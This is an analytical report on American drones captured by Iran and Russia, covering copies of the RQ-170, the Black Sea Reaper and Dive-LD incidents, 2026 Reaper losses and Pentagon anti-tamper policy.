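Iran then built a family of these drones. The Shahed 171 Simorgh is supposedly full-sized, the Shahed 191 Saegheh is about 60 percent of full size and the Shahed 161 about 40 percent, according to an Iranian analyst's chart in The Aviationist (2026). The two smaller sizes also have propeller versions. The names are used inconsistently, and some analysts use "Saegheh" only for a propeller version. A promotional video from November 2023 showed workers lifting bodies out of molds and installing electronics, with more airframes lined up behind them, so Iran was clearly making more than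 display models by then.

### A copied outline and copied technology

Most of the table's figures for the original RQ-170 come from *Lockheed Martin RQ-170 Sentinel* (Parsch, 2024). They are estimates, because the Air Force publishes no figures for it.

| Feature | RQ-170 | Simorgh | Saegheh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Tailless flying wing with two humps on top | Same outline, including the humps | Similar outline |
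| Wingspan | About 38 feet | About the same, if it is really full-sized | About 24 feet |
| Engine | One turbofan | A jet, according to Iran | A small jet, or a piston engine with a propeller |
| Landing gear | Wheels | Wheels on the 2014 exhibit | No wheels on the 2019 version, which takes off from a rail or a moving vehicle |
| Sensors | A camera, with room for a radar or other equipment | Little shown in public | No visible targeting system at first, later a small camera under the nose |
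| Weapons | None | Bombs, according to Iran | Carried underneath at first, later in an internal bay |
| Signs of low radar visibility | Shape, grille over the engine inlet, probably an absorbing skin | Shape and grille; coating unknown | Shape and small size; coating unknown |

The humps on the RQ-170 hold its satellite-communications equipment. Iran copied the humps, but its drone industry still lagged in data links, among other areas, according to Nadimi (2016) in *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs*. The humps on a Simorgh could be nearly empty. Nadimi thought Iran might be close to matching the original's aerodynamics but still years away from reproducing its internal systems.

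The grille is easier to copy well enough to work. It keeps radar waves from reaching the front of the engine, which would reflect them strongly. Much of this effect depends on the openings being small compared with the radar's wavelength, and anyone who has the original can measure them. The coating is harder to copy, for the reason Elleman gave. No public source establishes what Iran used.

Iranian designers also adapted the RQ-170's design to their own needs. The Saegheh that the Guards unveiled in October 2016 was a scale model with four guided weapons mounted underneath, which would have made a real aircraft much easier to detect on radar. By January 2019, Janes reported, they had a version with an internal weapons bay. It had no wheels, so it probably landed by parachute. The Saegheh is a cheaper strike drone that borrows the RQ-170's shape, so it would be a mistake to judge it only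 as a failed copy.

The War Zone's *Iran’s RQ-170 Clone Crashes Suspiciously On 10th Anniversary Of The Real One* calls the Iranian drones crude and far less capable than the original, but a major threat because of their range and somewhat reduced radar signature. Getting the larger ones to fly at all was an achievement because they have no tail. Without a tail to keep it pointing forward, an aircraft tends to be unstable, so its control system has to make constant corrections. Iran could have written the control software itself, and nothing public suggests that it ran Lockheed's.

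### The drone that Israel shot down

On February 10, 2018, an Israeli Apache helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had flown from central Syria through northern Jordan into Israel. Until then, it had been unclear whether such drones existed outside mock-ups and altered photographs, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2018).

Brigadier General Tomer Bar, chief of staff of the Israeli Air Force, identified an Iranian drone as a Shahed 171, a copy of the RQ-170. Defense News (2018) quoted him as saying, "They more or less duplicated it … but I won't grade them." Bar's judgment is stronger evidence than any video from Tehran because Israel had the wreckage. Iran called the Israeli account "ridiculous".

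Bar may still have had the wrong model. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone analyst, saw no trail of hot air in the video, though a jet would normally leave one. Other experts thought the shape strongly resembled the Saegheh, but a military spokesman would not confirm the type, according to The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy*, a Washington Post story. In the same story, the Israeli military gives the drone a wingspan of about 85 feet, more than twice the likely span of the RQ-170. Iranian television had used that figure for the captured RQ-170 in 2011, which is odd because Iran had the aircraft and could have measured it. Somebody in Israel probably repeated the figure without measuring the wreck. A Saegheh, with a wingspan of about 24 feet, is the better guess.

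The shootdown is weaker evidence about stealth. Israeli officers said they had followed the drone from takeoff, and Inbar concluded that Iran needed to improve its stealth. Wim Zwijnenburg, coordinator of the European Forum on Armed Drones, thought Iran might not have managed to copy the radar-absorbing materials, and noted that the drone seemed to be flying low, possibly to avoid radar. But the officers credited "persistent intelligence", which could include intercepted radio signals or informants as well as radar, and a drone is much easier to find when defenders know it is coming. Israeli officials publicly discussed the drone's shape, route and, later, payload, but not its coating.

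Israeli officials changed their account of the Iranian drone's mission. In February, the head of Israel's Intelligence Ministry said the flight was a test of limits and "not an attack". In April, the Israeli military said the drone's remains and flight path showed that it was carrying explosives and had been sent to attack, according to the BBC's *Iranian drone was sent to Israel 'to attack'*.

In March 2021, Israeli F-35 fighters identified two more flying-wing drones on radar and shot them down in another country's airspace. Lappin and Binnie report in *IDF details Iranian UAV incursions* that Israel recovered the wreckage, identified a previously unknown type called the Shahed-197, and found handguns aboard, presumably for Palestinian militants. Iran's claims of success are harder to check. Its 2023 video includes strikes on ground targets. Some sources placed these strikes in Syria and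 Iraq and described them as attacks on the Islamic State. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command released video of a strike on a flying-wing drone on the ground, although The Aviationist warned that the target could have been a decoy.

Nobody has published how many of these drones flew missions without being caught, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the three known losses to Israel.

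### The ScanEagle and the Yasir

The ScanEagle, a small American reconnaissance drone, was easier for Iran to copy. It has a wingspan of about ten feet, a piston engine and a propeller, with no stealth shape or coating. In December 2012 Iran said it had seized one over the Persian Gulf, but US officials said there was no evidence of this. Two months later an Iranian news agency published photographs of several drones in a workshop, which it called a ScanEagle production line.

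Two months is suspiciously fast even for a simple aircraft. Either the workshop was for show or Iran had obtained a ScanEagle earlier. The second seems quite possible, because US forces used the drone widely in Iraq and Afghanistan, and several other armies in the region fly it. Nadimi considers the origin of Iran's ScanEagle uncertain.

Iran did build the copy, which it calls the Yasir (the spelling used in Tollast, 2025, *How Iran's American-style drones compare to US models*). Observers have seen it supporting Syrian government forces since 2013, so it was in use in a war within about a year of the claimed capture. By contrast, the first drone of the RQ-170 family that a foreign government is known to have recovered came down more than six years after Iran captured the original.

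### Russian and Chinese access

In 2013 Iran also presented a Yasir to Viktor Bondarev, a visiting Russian air force commander. No public record shows a similar handover of the RQ-170 or its parts, although many people have assumed one. In December 2011, Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?* guessed that flights to Tehran from Moscow and Beijing were "quite full" that week. Pike assumed that both countries got a look "once the price was right". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomber Not Derailed by Sentinel’s Loss* qualifies its claim of a handover with "presumably".

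The assumption is reasonable, but it is still a guess, even though three people have made it. Iran said that foreign governments had asked about the drone, and according to the Brookings commentary, Serbs sold parts of an American F-117 stealth fighter that crashed in the 1990s. The White House said in 2022 that Russian officials had visited Iran to examine drones, including the Shahed 191, but that is an Iranian drone derived from the RQ-170, not the captured aircraft. The question matters because Russia's and China's aircraft industries could make far more use of a coating sample or a sensor than Iran's could.

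### How much the loss mattered

Analysts who thought the loss minor could point to signs that the designers had expected to lose a drone eventually. The Brookings commentary adds that Iran lacked the skills and factories to reverse-engineer the drone "in a major way", and that the United States would not depend on the drone in a major strike. The Air Force said the loss had not changed its plans for a new stealth bomber. Its spokesman argued that advanced aircraft such as the B-2 and F-22 take 15 years or more from program start to service, and that stealth also depends on tactics, training and maintenance, none of which can be recovered from a wreck. He had an obvious reason to appear unconcerned, but his argument is sound when applied to copying the aircraft.

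The RQ-170's later use supports this view. In January 2026, an observer filmed one returning to Puerto Rico after the US operation to capture Venezuela's president. Bill Sweetman, the analyst who studied the 2011 photographs, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Know About the RQ-170 Drone, Venezuela, and Stealthy ISR* that the drone fills a gap between the Reaper and more secret aircraft such as the RQ-180. The Air Force would be unlikely to keep using it near modern air defenses if the capture had made it easy to find, though Venezuela's defenses may not have benefited from anything Iran learned.

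The argument that the loss was serious rests mainly on countermeasures. Elleman pointed out that Iran could aim radars at the captured aircraft, measure the reflections and adjust its radars to detect future stealth drones. It could also examine the cameras and other sensors to learn what the United States was looking for, and then hide its facilities better. The Brookings commentary, which plays down the loss overall, calls the sensors "the jewel". It mentions a type of radar, previously carried by the RQ-170, that lets a stealth aircraft search without being detected. Outside observers don't know whether the captured drone carried one, because Iran hid the underside. Sweetman doubts that the drone has room for more than one or two payloads, so it may have had only a camera.

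Houston Cantwell, a retired general who commanded a unit that flew RQ-170s, says that publishing more about the drone's capabilities would jeopardize its ability to get past air defenses. If information alone is that sensitive, the aircraft itself must have been useful to Iranian radar engineers. Iran's copies of the drone are a poor guide to how much those engineers learned, because Iran displays its drones at exhibitions but would have every reason to keep an improved radar secret.

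Public evidence suggests that Iran gained a useful airframe shape and plenty of propaganda material from captured drones, while the damage from copied electronics and coatings appears small. The damage from countermeasures could be larger, but its extent is unknown.

### The years between capture and copy

The mock-up came about two and a half years after the capture, and the claimed first flight almost three years after it. Copying even the drone's shape, which anti-tamper electronics do not protect, took Iran longer than Pike predicted. Iran had to find a suitable engine, learn to control a tailless aircraft and pay for the work under sanctions. The Guards also chose to add weapons, which the original never had.

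It is therefore impossible to say how much of the delay, if any, came from anti-tamper measures. The United States has not disclosed which ones the RQ-170 carried or whether they worked. A fair test would compare the RQ-170 with a similar but unprotected drone that Iran also captured, and the ScanEagle is far too simple for that. If Iran never reproduced the flight computer, strong encryption could be the reason, but so could a shortage of advanced chips or a decision that a cheap strike drone did not need one. Iran could also have broken the protection years ago and not disclosed it.

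## Drones lost since 2011, from the Black Sea to the 2026 war with Iran

US officials have never said what protection the RQ-170 carried. But after an MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone for surveillance and strikes, went down in the Black Sea in March 2023, two US officials told reporters that the United States had erased the drone's sensitive software before it hit the water.

### A Reaper in the Black Sea

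On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper in international airspace southwest of Crimea. According to CBS News' *Moscow will try to retrieve U.S. drone wreckage in Black Sea*, they made 19 passes over more than half an hour, blasting the drone with exhaust and trying to soak it in fuel, until one of them clipped its rear propeller. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had gone out of control. In response, the US military released video from the drone's camera, which it said showed a bent propeller (U.S. European Command, *US Air Force MQ-9 camera footage*, 2023).

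The Reaper could no longer stay in the air, but its operators could apparently still send it commands. Pentagon spokesman Patrick Ryder said that "we brought it down", and another official said it had glided from about 45 miles off Crimea to about 70 miles off. If it glided at 100 miles per hour, which is a rough guess, the operators had at least 15 minutes after the collision to send commands. They also had half an hour's warning before the collision, while the fighters made their passes.

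*Austin says US will continue to fly drones over Black Sea*, a CNN story by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, attributes the report of the erasure to two unnamed US officials. Named officials were vaguer. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "mitigating measures". John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, who had spoken for the Pentagon when Iran took the RQ-170, said the United States had made it impossible for Russia to learn anything of intelligence value from the remains. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023) attributes the statement about erased software to Kirby, but CNN's own story does not. According to an ABC News report carried by Southern Illinois Now, Ryder said only that the United States "took steps to protect information aboard that aircraft" and declined to give details.

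The erasure is likely, but no outsider has confirmed that the command worked, and the extent of the erasure is unknown. "Sensitive software" could mean everything in the drone's memory, or only the decryption keys, which an operator can delete in a moment, leaving the rest unreadable.

Russian forces reached the crash site within about a day. Amateur radio listeners recorded their ships and aircraft discussing the recovery over four hours, starting about eight hours after the collision. The crews talked about the engine casing, nose, wing and gas tank, and one unit reported bringing up three parts of the frame, according to a New York Times story summarized in This Week in Amateur Radio's *Amateur radio hobbyists catch Russians talking about recovering downed US drone*. Two days after the crash, a US official said Russian ships did not appear to have recovered any parts, according to the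 Reuters story *Pentagon* (2023). Another official told CNN that the Russians had picked up small pieces, such as fiberglass. The radio traffic is better evidence than either statement because the crews were coordinating real work, although crews on an open channel know that others may be listening.

Russia would learn little from floating pieces of wing and fuel tank. The electronics were more likely to sink, and Milley put the depth at 4,000 feet or more. A Crimean news outlet, citing a source close to Russia's defense ministry, said Russia had raised debris from 900 meters, about 3,000 feet. The figures differ, but neither side had published the wreck's position, and suitably equipped ships can work at both depths.

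In April 2023 Moscow also claimed to have recovered the Reaper's onboard electronic equipment and learned "invaluable information" about several critical components, according to *Russia ‘gains key intelligence’*, which repeats the claim second-hand. No public evidence supports the claim, but it does not conflict with the American account, because erasing software leaves the circuits in place. An engineer can still measure which frequencies a recovered radio receiver accepts and how well it filters out interference, if the crash and salt water have not ruined it. Erasure alone therefore could not justify Kirby's assurance, which also depended on the deep water, and Ryder cited both the erasure and the depth.

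Remote erasure depends heavily on circumstances. In the Black Sea case, the operators had a working link, plenty of warning and some control over the descent. The RQ-170's operators seem to have had none of these, and the operators of many of the Reapers lost in 2026 probably had less warning.

### The Dive-LD and the Pentagon's reply

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. A ceasefire in April slowed the fighting, but strikes resumed within weeks, many of them around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. On September 8, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had trapped an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the strait, and called it one of the most modern the United States had.

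Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, an underwater drone made by the California company Anduril. The Dive-LD is 19 feet long, can work for up to ten days without returning to base, and can map the seabed, hunt for mines or inspect cables. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton compared Iran's photograph with pictures of the US Navy's Dive-LDs. On the day of the announcement, Sutton (2026) reported in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* that the nose cone, flood holes, seam, X-shaped rudders and small transparent mast all matched. Sutton could not tell from the photograph what equipment was inside.

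Responding to Iran's claim, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that an underwater drone had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" while surveying regional waters, but did not address whether Iran had it. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports that the Pentagon described the drone as an older model that had no classified sonar or radar aboard and had not gathered sensitive data. Anduril did not comment, and Reuters could not verify Iran's account.

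When a drone breaks down and floats to the surface, whoever reaches it first can, in practice, keep it, so the Iranian and American accounts could both be mostly true. Iran has not shown that its forces caused the failure. The photograph makes it fairly certain that they had the drone, or at least got close enough to photograph it half submerged.

If the reply is accurate about the equipment, somebody decided before the mission what the Navy could risk losing. Anduril advertises the Dive-LD's roomy payload bays and open interfaces, which let a customer fit different sensors for different jobs. For a survey close to Iran, the Navy could install an ordinary sonar, the kind sold commercially for seabed mapping, and keep a classified one for safer waters.

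The choice matters a great deal with a mine-hunting sonar, because a captor can test mines against it, changing their shape, coating or depth in the mud until it no longer detects them. That would make every sonar of that type less effective. Iran would gain much less from a commercial sonar, because it could probably have bought or studied something similar already.

Another reason to keep secrets off underwater drones is that radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so operators can't send a submerged drone the kind of command that reportedly erased the Reaper's software. The drone would have to detect its own capture and erase itself, which risks a false alarm during a ten-day mission. It also couldn't rely on a crash to trigger the erasure, because a submarine that breaks down may just drift.

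Even without classified sonar or radar, the drone could have carried radio keys or navigation software worth protecting. "Sensitive data" is the Pentagon's own judgment, and even a routine survey could show Iran which parts of the seabed the Navy cares about. The Pentagon also had a strong incentive to call the loss harmless whatever the drone contained. But its claim was more specific than anything officials said about the RQ-170's contents, and a false claim would have been risky because Iran had the hardware and could expose the lie on television.

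Iranian engineers could also learn from parts of the Dive-LD that are not secret, such as its batteries, pressure seals and control surfaces. Sutton considers it much more sophisticated than Iran's own underwater drones, at least two types of which Iran has supplied to the Houthi movement in Yemen. Sutton also thinks Iran might share the Dive-LD with Russia or China, though they probably have less to learn from an older model.

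### Removing secrets instead of protecting them

Leaving secrets out is an alternative to anti-tamper protection, and it suits attritable drones, the kind that are cheap enough for their owner to expect and accept losing them. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose that each mission has a 1 percent chance of ending with the drone in enemy hands, in a condition worth studying. The chance of at least one such capture in *n* missions is

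1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

or about 10 percent after 10 missions, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. One good specimen may be all that a captor needs to understand a design. An owner who flies a type hundreds of times near an enemy should therefore plan on the enemy getting one.

Anti-tamper protection delays a captor from extracting sensitive technology, and that delay starts running at the first capture. Removing the technology before the drone flies protects it with no time limit. This protection also can't fail because of a flat battery, a broken link or an alarm that misses a careful intruder, since the captor has nothing to extract.

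Leaving sensitive technology off a drone reduces its performance. A drone with an ordinary camera captures less detail than one with the best camera available, and some missions are impossible without the secret technology. The US could not have sent the RQ-170 over Iran without its stealth shape. Designers could at most leave out the most sensitive coatings and sensors, as some analysts think they did.

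The military can reduce the secrets a drone carries without giving up the functions that depend on them. The drone can send raw images home for analysis, which keeps the interpreting software on the ground. Its crew can also load only that day's cryptographic keys. This precaution would have spared the United States some trouble when the EP-3E landed on Hainan with nearly a month's supply. However, sending raw images requires a good link, which an enemy can jam, and a drone that must keep working without the link has to carry more of its software.

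Anti-tamper protection is harder to justify on cheap drones. The Dive-LD costs about $2.5 million, according to a 2024 figure cited by Reuters. A hypothetical $100,000 set of protected electronics would add 4 percent to that price, but it would nearly quadruple the price of a $35,000 attack drone. (The Pentagon does not publish what the electronics really cost.) A buyer who wants thousands of drones will usually choose more drones over protected ones.

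In July 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for large numbers of cheaper surveillance and attack drones. It called the current reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million each "unsustainable" against cheap air defenses, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). The unit assumes that many of the new drones will be lost.

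Cheap drones can still carry valuable secrets. The Pentagon wants the replacements to attack in swarms, and at least some of the drones in a swarm would have to carry the software that coordinates it. The enemy could get a copy from any of those drones that is lost. Removing a classified sensor is easier, because the drone flies just as well with a lesser one.

### Target drones near the Strait of Hormuz

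From late October 2026, the Revolutionary Guards repeatedly claimed to have used electronic warfare to seize an American MQM-170 near the strait and land it intact. The MQM-170 Outlaw, made by Griffon Aerospace, is a small propeller-driven target drone. Air-defense crews normally use it to practice tracking and shooting, so it would be unusual to find one over a war zone.

On November 16, the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed its fourth MQM-170, which it counted as the eighth drone of any type that Iranian forces had captured intact around the Strait of Hormuz, according to Bahtic (2026), in *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz*. On December 6 it announced its "tenth American drone" there, according to Press TV's *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026), though some reports count eleven. If both announcements use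 the same numbering, at most six of the ten were MQM-170s.

All these numbers come from Iran. Washington denied the late-October capture, according to Libertad Digital's *Irán dice que ha capturado un dron estadounidense MQM-170 cerca de Ormuz* (2026). Iran published a picture of a drone, so the denial may have concerned how the drone came down, as with the RQ-170 and the Dive-LD, rather than whether Iran has it.

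The Guards say they disrupted the drone's control systems and then took over its flight guidance. Disruption is easy to believe. A takeover is more plausible here than it was with the RQ-170, because a small target drone is slow, not stealthy, and less likely to have a hardened navigation system. The Texas team needed to know its drone's position to within meters, and Iranian radars could track an Outlaw far better than an RQ-170. It is not publicly known whether these drones accept unencrypted satellite signals, which would leave them open to GPS spoofing.

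An intact drone is still weak evidence of a takeover. Designers commonly give target drones a parachute or a belly that can withstand a rough landing so they can be reused. If the drone was programmed to land gently when it lost its radio link, Iran needed only to jam the radio and collect it. Jamming would also be much easier to repeat several times in six weeks than precisely forging navigation signals.

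The United States has not explained why the drones were there. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests that a target drone could be particularly useful for provoking Iran's air defenses so that others can collect intelligence on them. An air-defense battery is hardest to find while its radar is off. Its crew can keep the radar off for days, but when an aircraft approaches, they must either let it pass or switch the radar on to track it. If they switch it on, American aircraft at a safe distance can record the radar's direction, frequency and pulse pattern. Two aircraft measuring the direction from different places can locate the radar where the lines cross.

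Finding an Iranian air-defense battery would be worth far more than an Outlaw target drone. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) describes how American long-endurance drones identified, watched and destroyed Iranian air defenses during the war, and sometimes passed a battery's position to other forces that then attacked it. A target drone is well suited to the first step, getting the battery to reveal itself, because its makers designed it to imitate an enemy aircraft on radar and because losing it to the battery's fire would matter little.

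Iran gives a similar purpose for the drone. Press TV's *IRGC Navy captures US MQM-170 drone intact in electronic warfare operation* (2026) says it was tracking and identifying air-defense and electronic-warfare systems. That would require the drone to carry a receiver, whereas in Trevithick's version it can be nearly empty while other aircraft collect the signals. The difference matters for anti-tamper protection because a receiver could show Iran which signals the Americans can detect, and so how to change its radars to avoid detection. A nearly empty decoy would give Iran a simple autopilot, an ordinary radio and perhaps a record of its route.

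If the drones were decoys, Iran's success in capturing them may have served the American purpose. A jammer, like a radar, reveals its position and the form of its signal when it transmits. Each landing that the Guards celebrated could have let the United States record the signal that caused it. That would also explain why the United States kept sending a drone that Iran said it could capture at will, though a simpler explanation is that the drones were cheap and nobody saw a reason to stop.

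Iran might still find a use for the airframes. According to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026), Iran's fast, jet-powered Karrar drone derives from the MQM-107 Streaker, an American target drone that Iran acquired before the 1979 revolution. Iran did not need to capture the Streaker, which had little in it to protect. But the Outlaw is much slower than the Streaker, and Iran already makes many small propeller drones.

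### Reaper wreckage in 2026

Most of the American drones lost in the 2026 war with Iran were Reapers, which probably also held most of the advanced electronics that Iran could have recovered. US figures come mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. Martinez (2026) gave an early count for ABC News, and the fullest count appeared in *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists losses from public reports for members of Congress. Iran's total comes from official Iranian military statistics cited in Ramazani's *How Iran's air defenses destroyed over 170 US-Israeli drones* (2026).

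| Date in 2026 | Figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 17 | More than a dozen Reapers lost | Two US officials |
| April 8 | Over 170 US and Israeli drones destroyed | Iran's military |
| May | About 135 Reapers left | An Air Force general, in testimony to the Senate |
| August 13 | At least 45 Reapers lost | Three US officials |
| October 5 | 45 Reapers, three MQ-1s and one MQ-4C lost or damaged | Congressional Research Service, from public reports |

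The American figures are consistent if the general's count of 135 remaining Reapers covered only the Air Force. The Air Force had 165 before the war, so it would have lost about 30 by May, which falls between the March and August counts. The Marine Corps had another 20 and had lost none of them by August. If the general had meant the whole fleet of 185, about 50 would have been lost by May, more than the officials reported in August.

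The October and August figures are the same number, taken from the same newspaper story, so the October figure doesn't confirm the August one and could omit losses since mid-August. The pre-war fleet figure also excludes Reapers that belong to intelligence agencies.

Iran's total can't be compared directly with these because it includes Israeli drones and stops at the April ceasefire. By then the United States had probably lost no more than about 30 Reapers, so Iran would have had to destroy about 140 other drones in less than six weeks for its figure to be right. That is possible, since Israel flies many drones and the count may include small ones. But air-defense crews in any war tend to overcount, because two batteries can each claim the same aircraft and one counted as destroyed may get home damaged.

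Neither side's total is a count of the wrecks Iran has. Martinez reported that Iranian fire destroyed some Reapers on the ground, so their wreckage stayed at American or allied bases. Others probably fell into the Gulf. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Iran's allies in Yemen and Iraq also threatened the drones, so those allies may have some of the wrecks. A Reaper hit by a missile at altitude may reach the ground as scattered fragments, but these can include an undamaged circuit board.

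Other losses may have left better specimens. An official told the Post that an unspecified number of Reapers crashed after their communications link failed. Without the link, the remote erasure reported over the Black Sea would have been impossible. Unless operators acted before the link failed, only an automatic erasure system on board could have protected the software. The Pentagon has not said whether Reapers have such a system or whether it worked, and the official did not say where these drones fell.

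A Reaper can carry a camera turret, a radar, a satellite link and Hellfire missiles. The Air Force puts its price at $30 million to $50 million, depending on the sensors and weapons, so the equipment makes up much of the value. The 45 losses cost at least $1.3 billion. They are worth much less to Iran, and their value to it does not grow in proportion to the number lost, because an engineer who has studied one camera turret learns little more from the tenth. Iran may well have had Reaper parts before the war, since it arms the Houthis, who shot down a Reaper over Yemen in 2019.

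Extra wrecks also give a laboratory spare flight computers to practice on. Stored images and routes differ from flight to flight, so even a familiar type of drone can provide new information. For example, a record of which sites a Reaper watched last week is useful to Iran as long as it can still move what was there.

In November 2026 Iran claimed to be reverse-engineering captured American drones. It has the engineers to try, having built drones of roughly the Reaper's class since the Shahed 129, which first flew in 2012, according to IISS. The Reaper's airframe would therefore be of limited interest. Iran would benefit more from better cameras and satellite links, which are the parts it has found hardest to make.

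Like Iran's early announcements about its RQ-170 copy, the claim is weak evidence on its own. A downed Iranian drone containing a recognizable copy of a Reaper part, for example, would settle the matter.

### LUCAS and the Shahed-136

In the war with Iran, US forces also used LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. The Shahed-136 has a triangular wing, a small piston engine and a propeller, and it flies to a programmed target and explodes there. Russia began firing large numbers at Ukraine in 2022, and examples soon became easy to get. LUCAS costs about $35,000. US forces first used it in combat on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, and Iranians later reportedly found at least one.

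Anti-tamper protection could hardly have prevented the American copy of Iran's Shahed. Its shape is visible in any photograph, its engine is a type common in light aircraft and large model planes, and much of its electronics is commercial. An American company could have designed such a drone decades ago. The United States mainly learned from the Shahed's use in a real war that a slow, crude, long-range drone was worth building if it was cheap enough to fire in large numbers. Coatings and encryption cannot hide that, because other countries can see it whenever the drone is used.

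Iran's copies of American drones fit the same pattern. Iran copied the simple ScanEagle far faster than the RQ-170, and convincingly reproduced only the outline of the latter. Copying went quickly in both directions when a builder could learn most of what they needed from the finished object, and slowed when the value lay in manufacturing steps, materials or software that the builder could not see.

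The comparison is not entirely fair to Iran, because the United States has far more money and industry. A rich country could presumably copy a complex drone faster than Iran could. The Shahed case shows only that a capable rival can easily copy a simple drone, whatever the owner does to the electronics.

Iran therefore has little to gain from the airframe of a captured LUCAS. It also does not need a wreck to work out countermeasures against the basic type, since it has known for years how fast a Shahed flies, how it sounds and how it appears on radar. Admiral Cooper boasted that the Americans had made the drone better, and Iranian engineers would look first for any improvements in navigation, communications or resistance to jamming. Iran could put these straight into its own drones, because the rest of the aircraft is already compatible.

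## The Pentagon's rules on what must be protected

While a weapon is in development, Pentagon rules require its program manager to identify what is most worth hiding from a captor, such as any American improvements in LUCAS. Anti-tamper protection covers only what is on the resulting list.

### From two memorandums to a directive

In February 1999 the under secretary in charge of buying weapons issued a memorandum on using anti-tamper techniques in weapon programs. A second followed in January 2001, and that year the Pentagon chose the Air Force as its executive agent for anti-tamper, the service that manages the subject for all the others. The term "critical program information" dates from a 1997 directive, according to *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022), a briefing by the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper.

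Directive 5200.47E replaced both memorandums in September 2015 and is still the main policy. The Department of Defense last changed it in December 2020. That change only moved responsibility from one office to another, based on an email sent five days earlier. Much of the text still assigns duties to an under secretary whose job the Pentagon split in two in 2018.

Two instructions accompany the directive. Instruction 5200.39, from 2015, defines critical program information. Instruction 5000.83, from 2020, covers protecting military technology more broadly, including against spies and cyberattacks. It lists battlefield loss as a way an enemy can get advanced technology to reverse-engineer. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) reprints Instruction 5000.83 with the department's additions.

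In November 2022 Woods told an industry conference that officials were updating the directive to clarify responsibilities for reverse-engineering threats. No new version has appeared in *DoW Issuances*, the official list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself). The list's page of directives has entries as late as June 2026. Its page of instructions runs to late August 2026 and shows no change to either instruction since 2021.

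Some of the rules and guidance around the directive did change. The DoD Executive Agent for Anti-Tamper published new technical guidance, the "AT Framework", and ran courses on it in 2025, according to its *Anti-Tamper Framework Training*. In January 2026 the Pentagon replaced the process by which the armed forces agree on what a new weapon must do, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Instruction 5000.83 still makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for getting anti-tamper into requirements through the old process, though he may well do the same under the new one.

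### What counts as critical

The directive defines anti-tamper as systems engineering meant to "prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information in American weapons, including export versions. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines critical program information as "U.S. capability elements that contribute to the warfighters' technical advantage" and that would undermine American military preeminence if compromised. Its examples are software algorithms and specific hardware, either on the weapon itself or on its training and maintenance equipment.

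The exclusions are at least as important for a captured drone. Critical program information does not include waypoints, target locations, logistics information, cryptographic products or unmodified commercial products, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide for the people who run weapon programs. It also does not include data from a weapon's sensors, although those data may be classified, according to *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023).

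Most of what Iran publicly claimed to have read from the RQ-170 would fall outside the Pentagon's current definition of what must be protected. The video of a landing at Kandahar is sensor data, and the maintenance history is probably logistics information. Someone who captured a drone today could read both without any failure of its anti-tamper protection.

Other rules are supposed to cover such data. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) assigns information to classification and cybersecurity, and technology to anti-tamper and export control. Encryption has its own rules, and the National Security Agency checks that a weapon's encryption is as strong as its anti-tamper protection needs to be. A classified instruction from July 2011, whose title is public, covers the encryption of airborne imagery and drone control links. It was issued four months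 before Iran got the RQ-170, which makes it a little more likely that the drone's control link was encrypted, but nobody outside the government knows whether the instruction applied to a CIA mission or whether the drone complied.

The Pentagon has struggled to keep to one definition of critical program information. Woods found that by 2023 more than 100 of its policy documents used the term, and that some relied on a 2008 version covering anything whose compromise could significantly reduce a weapon's effectiveness or shorten its useful life. That is a much lower threshold than undermining military preeminence. A defense industry association complained that programs often identified such information inaccurately and inconsistently, and that "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter" because it spends money on old technology. Contractors benefit from fewer requirements, but Woods took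 the complaint about consistency seriously enough to set up a working group. In 2022 he suggested a separate term for secrets aboard the weapon, and in 2023 a single central definition that every other policy would have to follow, but neither is in force.

### An imaginary drone goes through the procedure

Suppose the Air Force wants a new surveillance drone. It will have an ordinary commercial camera, a radar-absorbing coating developed for an older aircraft, and new radar software that can track vehicles despite jamming. The program must get through these steps:

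| Step | Who decides | Who advises or reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Identify critical program information | Program manager, then the milestone decision authority | Engineering, security and intelligence specialists |
| Assess the risk | Program office | Defense Intelligence Agency, on the threat |
| Choose a level of protection | Program office, within the executive agent's guidance | Other programs with similar technology |
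| Write the anti-tamper plan | Program manager | The service's anti-tamper office |
| Approve the plan | Milestone decision authority; for the largest programs, the under secretary for research and engineering | Executive agent, in writing |
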